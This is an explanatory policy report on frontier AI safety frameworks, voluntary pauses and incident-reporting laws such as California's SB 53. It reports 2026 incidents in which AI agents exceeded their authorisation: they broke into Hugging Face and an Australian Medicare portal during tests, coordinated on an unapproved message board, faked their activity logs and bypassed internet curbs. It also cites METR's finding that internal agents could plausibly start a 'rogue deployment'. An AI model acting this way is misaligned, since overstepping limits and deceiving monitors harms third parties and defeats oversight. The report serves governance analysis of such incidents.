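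OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both on the 32-step attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times and GPT-5.5 three times.

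Anterola and colleagues compare GPT-5.5's earlier score with Mythos Preview's later one, which makes Anthropic's model look three times as successful. The later scores for both models make it twice as successful, but that difference could be due to chance. If the models were equally capable and the nine successes were shared between them at random, a gap of at least three would still appear more than a third of the time. Both models had finished the attack, though, so both would have met the proposed threshold.

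OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High. It added safeguards, started a programme that gave approved users greater access, and published its test results. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it required nothing comparable for Mythos Preview. The 2025 version had mentioned dangerous cyber abilities but did not yet set an exact threshold, and the 2026 version dropped the category.

Anthropic still took a precaution. Axios refers to the head start that cyber defenders were promised when the company unveiled Mythos. Managers chose this precaution, while OpenAI's followed from a published rule. An outsider could therefore have predicted OpenAI's response from its framework and complained if it had not happened, whereas Anthropic had made no promise about cyber safeguards that it could break.

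### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the policy's original version as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

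Anthropic's reason, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, is that safety is "a collective action problem", because the total risk depends on several developers. If one stops while the others continue, the others will still build dangerous models, and a company that may have been more careful will have less influence over them. Google DeepMind similarly says that its framework would protect society only if other developers took similar precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) accordingly includes recommendations for the whole industry. It also provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review.

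The new policy, like the exception in the Carnegie Endowment's primer, allows the company not to pause when rivals are close. If every developer reserves the same right, each can cite the others as a reason not to pause, and none will have to.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, still concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it will not follow. GovAI welcomes the new reports but says they rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself, and it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI is right if Anthropic would have broken the pledge anyway. But a company that breaks a clear promise has to explain itself at the time, and that prospect might have helped the people inside the company who wanted to stop.

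Zhu traced individual commitments from the 2025 policy to the new one and found 86 material changes. Of these, 56 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document; four strengthened a commitment; and 26 added a new one. Anthropic's published explanation omitted 27 of the changes and described another 31 only in general terms.

Zhu examined twelve revisions by seven developers and reports that 75 per cent of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Counting new commitments as well lowers the share to just under half, although a new promise to publish a report does not necessarily make up for a lost promise to pause. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. This is awkward because the study is partly about the company that makes Claude. The direction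 of change stayed much the same when other Claude models coded a sample, but those models could share the first models' errors.

The wording of a threshold can also turn out to be wrong once a model comes near it. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that "many models already" met its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it was read literally. It said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, had not crossed the threshold. It also indicated that it would probably revise the wording, and its list of changes says that a version that took effect on May 26 revised the threshold. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but it interpreted and then rewrote its own rule after seeing the result.

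Google DeepMind made its threshold for automated AI research harder to check. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of "substantially accelerating". Zhu found that a later version removed both the figure and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

California's SB 53 offers limited protection against such changes. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but they can change a framework as long as they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer can therefore legally avoid a threshold by rewriting it openly.

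### Did a threshold require the 2026 pauses?

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said of its upcoming model Astra that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", as quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Of the decisions that summer, this came closest to a published threshold working as intended, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. But that rule applies once a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI had not established that Astra had reached it, so managers chose to act before the rule required them to.

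OpenAI designated the finished model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical on September 1 and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical if it decides that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as its framework requires.

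OpenAI paused some of its other training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, though no capability threshold required it to. Managers made that decision themselves, even if evidence about Astra from the same summer made it easier.

OpenAI's September pause went much further than the 30-minute rule required. The rule covered the training run that set off the alert on September 20. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other use of them that involved tools.

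The automatic stop had failed that day. *The Law of Stop* compares four corporate frameworks and finds that none requires the developer to build a way to interrupt its systems, which makes such failures more likely. SB 1047, a California bill, would have required one, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had dropped its cyber category in February, so it had no cyber threshold, and it had no general pledge to pause. This too therefore looks like a decision by managers, and it counts against the view that only a binding rule can make a developer stop work.

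OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, exposed a different gap. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. METR lists the three risks that OpenAI's framework tracks as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework's thresholds measure ability in these areas, so they don't cover a model's tendency to exceed its instructions.

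The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution by OpenAI's managers than of a working threshold. The framework arguably required the decision indirectly, because if the model was Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI needed safeguards that worked, and it would be hard to show that they did for a model that ignored its limits. But the public reports don't establish that OpenAI reasoned this way.

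Managers who act without a rule may respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the framework, but they can also end a pause whenever they like. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Outsiders cannot tell when that condition is met, because it depends on the company's confidence.

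### Putting outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers host embedded evaluators, outside experts who would assess models from within the company. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators would address part of GovAI's complaint about self-reporting.

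METR had already shown that outsiders could learn a good deal about AI companies' internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how, for its first Frontier Risk Report, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. An evaluator who waited for a model's public release would have missed this risk.

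Evaluators with access inside a company could also check whether it is delaying releases. The proposed threshold for AI research uses release dates to calculate how quickly a company's models are improving, so a company could slow the apparent rate by holding a model back. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside audits might then be necessary. Evaluators could also measure how well a company keeps unapproved users away from a restricted model, a figure that the cyber calculation needs and that Anterola and colleagues had to guess.

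Outside evaluators depend on the company's goodwill for access unless a contract or law guarantees it. An early version of OpenAI's framework promised to continue enabling external research and government access. Zhu found that the next version kept only a clause leaving third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. Zhu also found that none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned the change. An embedded evaluator would be in a similar position if the company could withdraw the invitation after an unwelcome finding.

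Even a secure evaluator changes only who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Unless the agreement says otherwise, the company still decides whether to stop. The evaluator's main power would be to tell the board, a regulator or the public that the company had broken its own rule by going ahead, and the rule would have to be clear enough for the evaluator to tell.

Such an evaluator could check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait, because someone inside the company could see when training finished and whether anyone used the new model for research in the next two weeks. The evaluator could also judge whether the model "advances the frontier", and an outsider's judgement on that would be worth more than Anthropic's own.

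## What triggers do AI incident laws use, and what did they miss in 2026?

An incident law can make a company tell the authorities that a model has done something dangerous, which an embedded evaluator cannot do. California's SB 53 has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The European Union's AI Act imposes two reporting duties, and a voluntary code of practice sets detailed deadlines for the one that covers the most capable models.

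All of these rules set incident thresholds, and the response they require is mainly a report. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports developers send and may pass them on. The law doesn't require anyone to contain the incident or pause the model. It can therefore do little more than inform officials, and only if its trigger covers the right events.

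### Triggers with and without harm

A trigger that requires death, injury or damage produces few false alarms, but it cannot catch a near miss. Each set of rules combines such triggers with at least one that does not require such harm.

| Rules | Events that count only if they cause death, injury, damage or serious disruption | Events that count without such harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true; loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, under two further conditions |
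| RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Incidents such as a model acting without a user's request, if they give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Death or serious harm to health; serious harm to property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights |
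| EU Code of Practice | The same kinds of harm | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

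New York's legislature first chose a wider trigger. A spokesman for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press, in *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, that the trigger could include "events that haven't yet led to harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that based much of it on SB 53, so the law that takes effect is closer to California's than the table suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar state laws and bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Any weakness in California's definition may therefore spread to other states.

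| Rules | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, any suitable authority | $1 million | Since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | New York State, which is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | From January 1, 2027 |
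| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Since August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Set by each member state | In practice from December 2027 |
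| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | None of its own | Voluntary, since August 2025 |

SB 53 and Article 55 already bind developers. Article 73 covers systems such as recruitment software and medical devices, but the EU has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Code binds only companies that sign it, though signing is a convenient way to show compliance with Article 55.

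The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty would be $1.2 billion in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The California Assembly's *SB 53* (2025), a committee analysis of the bill, records that legislators had cut California's maximum from $10 million while trying to satisfy opponents.

### The Hugging Face break-in

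SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had given the agents targets inside the test and had not authorised an attack on another company.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| July 9–13 | Agents carry out about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet and get into Hugging Face's servers |
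| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it has detected and stopped by itself |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |
| August 10 | A California official tells legislators that the incident fell below SB 53's threshold |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, publish their findings |

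The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing, gives the dates of the attack. It also cites a Politico report that one of the two models involved was already publicly available. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that the attack matched an "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own tests, and its technical report says it did so on July 20.

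The scale of the attack became clear only in late August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents had found a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, while early accounts said they were trying to steal the answers.

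The investigators depended on OpenAI in several ways. They examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had noticed something wrong in May. They also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the failure. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's work used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run a model from the same family as one of the attackers. None of this makes the figures wrong, but they cover only what the agents did in those 18 days, not what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June.

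Anthropic then disclosed on July 30 that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta also disclosed an incident. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover these incidents either, according to Mission Local.

### Was it a critical safety incident?

Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". The definition of a critical safety incident has four clauses, and the first three support his conclusion.

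The first clause applies when someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation and this results in death or bodily injury. It doesn't cover the Hugging Face incident because no account describes anyone being hurt, though an intruder there might conceivably reach a frontier model's weights, since the site hosts so many models.

The second covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The agents' conduct closely fits the description of such a risk, since they attacked another company without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the reported harm to Hugging Face is far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A lawyer might argue that smaller harm counts if it came from an event that could have become catastrophic, but the wording doesn't easily support that reading.

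The third clause covers loss of control of a frontier model, and OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but the clause also requires death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough, although Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, suggested at the hearing that loss of control counts only if it could foreseeably cause 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Property damage doesn't count under this clause, so a model out of control could destroy $900 million of property without injuring anyone and fall outside both the second and third clauses.

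The fourth clause is much harder to dismiss because it doesn't require harm. It applies when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Faking activity logs looks like deception aimed at monitoring. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. The exclusion's phrase "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure whether a model could break into a practice target, not whether it would falsify its logs. The exclusion would clearly apply to a test of whether a model would hide its actions from its developer.

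OpenAI has a better defence under the condition about increased risk. Its witness, John Lindsay, told legislators that the test had combined several conditions that were not representative of normal use, including reduced safeguards. But hundreds of agents had carried out a real attack on an uninvolved company without human direction, which most people would take as evidence that a much worse attack had become more likely. The law provides no baseline for measuring the increase, so a reasonable official could decide either way. The phrase "did not meet the threshold" makes the question sound more settled than it is.

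One reason may be timing, since Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, when there was less public evidence of deception. Many people also seem to have been working from a shortened version of the law. The Assembly's background paper describes the reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and leaves out the deception clause. Bauer-Kahan also left it out when she listed the thresholds at the hearing, and Snow did not correct her. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of the hearing, shows that Snow acknowledged the state had learned of the incidents from voluntary public disclosure, and that no company had been required to report them.

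SB 53 did give the state another possible source of information. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Their published frameworks must also address models that get around oversight. OpenAI might have mentioned the irregular activity from May in one of its summaries, but the public cannot tell because they are confidential.

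### How wide should the definition be?

The narrow trigger was a political choice. In the last weeks before SB 53 passed, its supporters limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The act's chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows that this definition includes tampering with model weights that damages property, and that the chapter covers all foundation models, including those below the computing threshold. The wider definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not widen the duty to report.

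Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have worked better. He told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. That wording fits the attack well. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits.

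In July Wiener had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong, though unfinished. The two positions are compatible, since he had written both SB 1047 and SB 53 and accepted the weaker SB 53 because Newsom would sign it. He was also running for Congress at the time. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, did not regret opposing it and said that regulation belonged at the federal level.

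Newsom's officials argue for a narrow definition. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This position has some merit, because AI companies suffer ordinary break-ins like any other business, and an office that receives reports of them all may overlook the important ones. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in 2026, which suggests how many reports a broad definition could produce. Detailed reports may also expose trade secrets or describe weaknesses that others could exploit.

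About ten people could read 20,000 reports in a year if each report took an hour. The state could also set a trigger between mass casualties and every minor fault, by requiring a report whenever a model gets into an outside organisation's systems without permission. That would exclude most internal misbehaviour and include the cases that left a third party worse off or uninformed.

OpenAI has proposed something similar, but for monitoring rather than reporting. On August 21, its global affairs team asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the post, which also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Unless legislators also added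 such conduct to the list of critical safety incidents, a developer could detect it without having to report it.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before it asked California for more regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who thinks the request may be partly intended to prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead. Darren Kimura, the head of another technology company, pointed out that competitors may find the new costs harder to absorb. OpenAI says its own improved safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The proposal can still be a good one even if it is self-interested, and a revenue threshold like the one already in SB 53 would shield small firms from most of the expense.

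One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and Kyla Guru, Anthropic's witness at the hearing, asked whether the threshold for applying the law should be lowered. Widening the definition of an incident would not cover incidents caused by models below that threshold.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Those definitions determine which models and companies the law covers. The department has no such duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident, the part that failed to produce a report in July. The reply Newsom's office gave to critics, that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", is therefore only partly true.

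Legislators have so far done more to set up outside checks on AI companies than to specify what the companies must report. At the end of August, California's legislature passed SB 813, which requires a state agency to certify, by January 2028, organisations that can independently test frontier models. Illinois passed the country's first law requiring outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws called on developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of development because they expected the technology to move faster than governments could.

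### A clock that starts at discovery

Every deadline in these laws starts when a developer discovers or becomes aware of something. The delay before anyone else hears of an incident has two parts:

total delay = time until the developer discovers the incident + time until it reports it.

A deadline limits only the time between recognising an incident and reporting it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI identified its agents on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21, which would have met even the two-day and 72-hour limits in the table if a public statement had counted as a report. But the attack had begun on July 9, and by the time OpenAI recognised it, the victim had already detected, stopped and announced it.

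The Australian case was slower. OpenAI's agents got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI knew of the breach by August and notified the government in September. Tom's Hardware's count of 84 days must start from the breach, because 84 days from even the first of August would end in late October, after the notification.

The breach happened in June and OpenAI discovered it in August, so at least 32 days passed before the company knew. Even a duty to report immediately on discovery would therefore have left Australia uninformed for at least a month. A 15-day limit starting at discovery would have expired by September 15 at the latest, and a 72-hour limit by September 3. The shorter limit would probably have led to an earlier notice, but most of the time that could have been saved was before OpenAI discovered the breach.

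| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders heard from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic's three cases | From April | July | July 30 |
| Medicare portal | June | August | September |

SB 53 would not have required a report on the Medicare breach unless the breach had injured someone or met the deception clause. Even then, the report would have gone to California. The reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows state officials to pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. It does not mention foreign governments or require anyone to tell the victim. Reports under the European Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches likewise go to European authorities, so ensuring that a victim in Canberra is told would take a rule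 requiring notice to victims.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery still stops a company from withholding news of an incident while it prepares a product launch or negotiates with investors. It also gives investigators a date to check against internal messages. But it gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. If a company doesn't review its logs, the deadline never starts to run, and under SB 53 the company can truthfully say that it reported everything it discovered.

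Anthropic missed three cases, the earliest from April, until it reviewed about 141,000 records of past tests after OpenAI's disclosure. If OpenAI had only sent a confidential report, Anthropic might not have looked, which is a reason not to keep such reports secret. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and provides only for a yearly summary without names.

The word "discover" is also open to some argument. OpenAI saw irregular activity in May but did not link the July attack to its agents until later. A company could claim that the clock starts only when it has confirmed what happened and that its own model did it. SB 1047 would have started the clock once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, a point that is harder to postpone.

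The monitoring duty that OpenAI requested would address the other part of the delay. In September, the company's own system raised an alert within 15 minutes, so quick detection is sometimes possible. A law could require such monitoring and treat a developer as knowing whatever its system flagged, so that the developer would not benefit from leaving alerts unread.

### Defining incidents before release

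A fixed list of incidents will always omit something. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that each provider work out in advance what would count as an incident for its own system. The design comes from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

Before releasing a frontier system, a provider would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. The main claim might be that the system does not create an unacceptable cyber risk. More specific claims, backed by test results, would support it, for example that the system cannot help a technical user without security training find and exploit flaws in a realistic setting. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case.

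The provider would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency containment, examine the system to find the cause, and require all relevant providers to improve their safeguards. These powers go far beyond the paperwork that follows a report under SB 53, and an agency that had them would not have had to accept an 18-day window chosen by the company under investigation.

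The definition also catches near misses without anyone having to predict them. Its weakness is the word "weakens". In terms of probability, an event E weakens a claim C whenever

P(E | C) < P(E | not C),

that is, whenever the event is less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an agency is 99 per cent sure of a claim, and then sees an event that is twice as likely if the claim is false. Its odds fall from 99 to 1 to 49.5 to 1, and it is still 98 per cent sure. Under a literal reading, this is a reportable incident. Users find small ways round a popular model's safeguards constantly, so the agency would need a minimum, such as any event that reduces confidence in a claim below 95 per cent. That minimum would be a new threshold to argue about, and few providers can put a reliable number on such confidence at present.

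Providers would also write the claims that determine what they must report. A company that claims its model cannot hack anything would have to report the first successful attack, so the Hugging Face break-in would have been an incident. If the company claimed only that its public safeguards stop most hacking, the break-in might not have counted, because the company could treat an attack with the safeguards switched off as consistent with its claim. An agency would therefore have to review the claims before release and reject any that no event could weaken.

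A larger gap for events like those of 2026 is that Ortega limits the proposal to systems already in public use, though he notes that providers could in principle write such cases for internal use. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released, and the attack took place during an internal test, so the proposal would have needed that extension to cover the whole incident. SB 53's reporting duty already includes internal use, and the report form has to state whether the incident involved it.

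### Putting SB 53 into practice

California can improve some things without changing the law. *Trust but Verify* (November 10, 2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, is a guide to the choices that remain open, including how officials should triage the incident information they receive. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, so some of its advice may reach people who can use it.

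According to the report, legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but people may suffer serious harm while legislators wait for proof. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies publish evidence about their own safety practices and government bodies check it. That is a sensible plan for a field that changes every few months, but it depends on the evidence being available before serious harm occurs.

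Three of the four clauses in SB 53's incident trigger apply only after somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred, even though the legislature's own findings call timely reports essential so that authorities know about "ongoing and emerging risks". Near misses are the best evidence available about a catastrophe that has not happened, but the law lets developers decide whether to report most of them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recognise at least part of this problem when they say California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

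They are more optimistic about verification than ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI, an advocacy group, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in the summer of 2026 largely supported this objection. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation only after Hugging Face's announcement and then OpenAI's admission. Certified testers under SB 813 could help from 2028, but testing a model before release is different from finding out what it did during training.

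In the meantime, officials could publish guidance on the fourth clause, with examples of deception that counts and an explanation of what demonstrates a materially increased risk. This would give developers less excuse to decide privately that their own cases fell just outside the definition. Officials could also invite voluntary reports of near misses. The law already encourages voluntary reports for smaller models, but only when the event would otherwise qualify. By the August hearing, the state had begun briefing developers on their obligations and writing procedures for serious reports.

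At that hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything yet. Snow answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not give a number. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If developers and officials keep to the narrow reading, that summary may leave out both the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins.

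## How can a trigger detect harm that is spread over many people?

The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins each had a date and a victim. Other harms from AI build up across thousands of people, and no single case looks serious enough to report. In January 2026, people acting independently used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent and post them on the social network X. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, by Francesca Gomez and colleagues, puts the peak at about 6,700 images an hour.

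Gomez and her colleagues, most of them at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, wrote a procedure for deciding when an AI incident should lead to an international response. They tried it on ten real cases, including this one.

### Eight checks in order

The procedure has eight criteria, which the group chose from 27 candidates found in AI rules and in fields such as finance, health and aviation. An assessor applies them in order and reaches one of three results: escalation, which calls for an international response; an alert, which offers other countries information or help; or no action.

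1. The assessor decides whether AI helped cause the incident, and records how confident that judgement is. Doubtful cases stay in the process while someone looks for more evidence.
2. The assessor checks whether the incident belongs to an excluded field, such as military use. The written procedure excludes none.
3. Three kinds of event lead straight to escalation, even if nobody has yet come to harm. They are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer's loss of the ability to correct or shut down its system.
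4. The assessor looks for recent incidents with the same root cause. If there are any, the assessor adds up the harm and treats the group as one incident.
5. The assessor puts the harm into categories, such as physical harm, financial loss or loss of privacy, and rates each from 1 to 5. A 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any category means escalation.
6. Confirmed harm in two or more countries means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if stopping it requires action abroad or the damage is irreversible.
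7. Permanent damage in one country means escalation if it has consequences for others, even when the incident itself is over.
8. A near miss leads to an alert if it could have been severe and the same failure might affect other developers or countries.

The time window for "recent" in the fourth check depends on the cause. It is about 30 days for a shared technical component, such as a model or a set of training data. It is 60 days for a shared setting, such as several companion chatbots that use the same methods to draw users in, and 90 days when separate models develop the same behaviour, such as flattering their users.

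| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Severe harm in several countries |
| Grok users made sexualised images without consent | Escalate | Regulators in 12 jurisdictions opened investigations |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Continuing harm across borders, with reported deaths |
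| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made fake news | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A linked Russian network planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm that is hard to remove from the models |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Researchers found it before any known attacker |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Possible severe harm if many agents did the same |
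| Police in India broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | No action | No confirmed link to AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | No action | Military use |
| A user whose violent chats OpenAI had flagged carried out a school shooting in Canada | No action | AI could have given warning but did not help cause the attack |

Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. Those totals are weak evidence of the procedure's accuracy, because the group chose the cases to cover different types of risk, tested its own procedure, and had no independent verdict to compare the results with. The sample is also slightly smaller than it looks, because the planted propaganda is part of the influence campaign listed above it.

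Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different answers, and they apply their own procedure inconsistently. They discard the Israeli case as military, although their second check excludes no field. They rate the combined harm from the Grok images at 3 in one place and at 4 to 5 in another. They also credit the severity rating with catching that case in one passage, but say in another that only the cross-border spread did. If the people who designed the procedure cannot apply it consistently without time pressure, officials are unlikely to do so in the first hours of a crisis. The test is mainly evidence of where such rules become ambiguous, and the group proposes further exercises with people from different institutions.

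### Four ways to miss a harm

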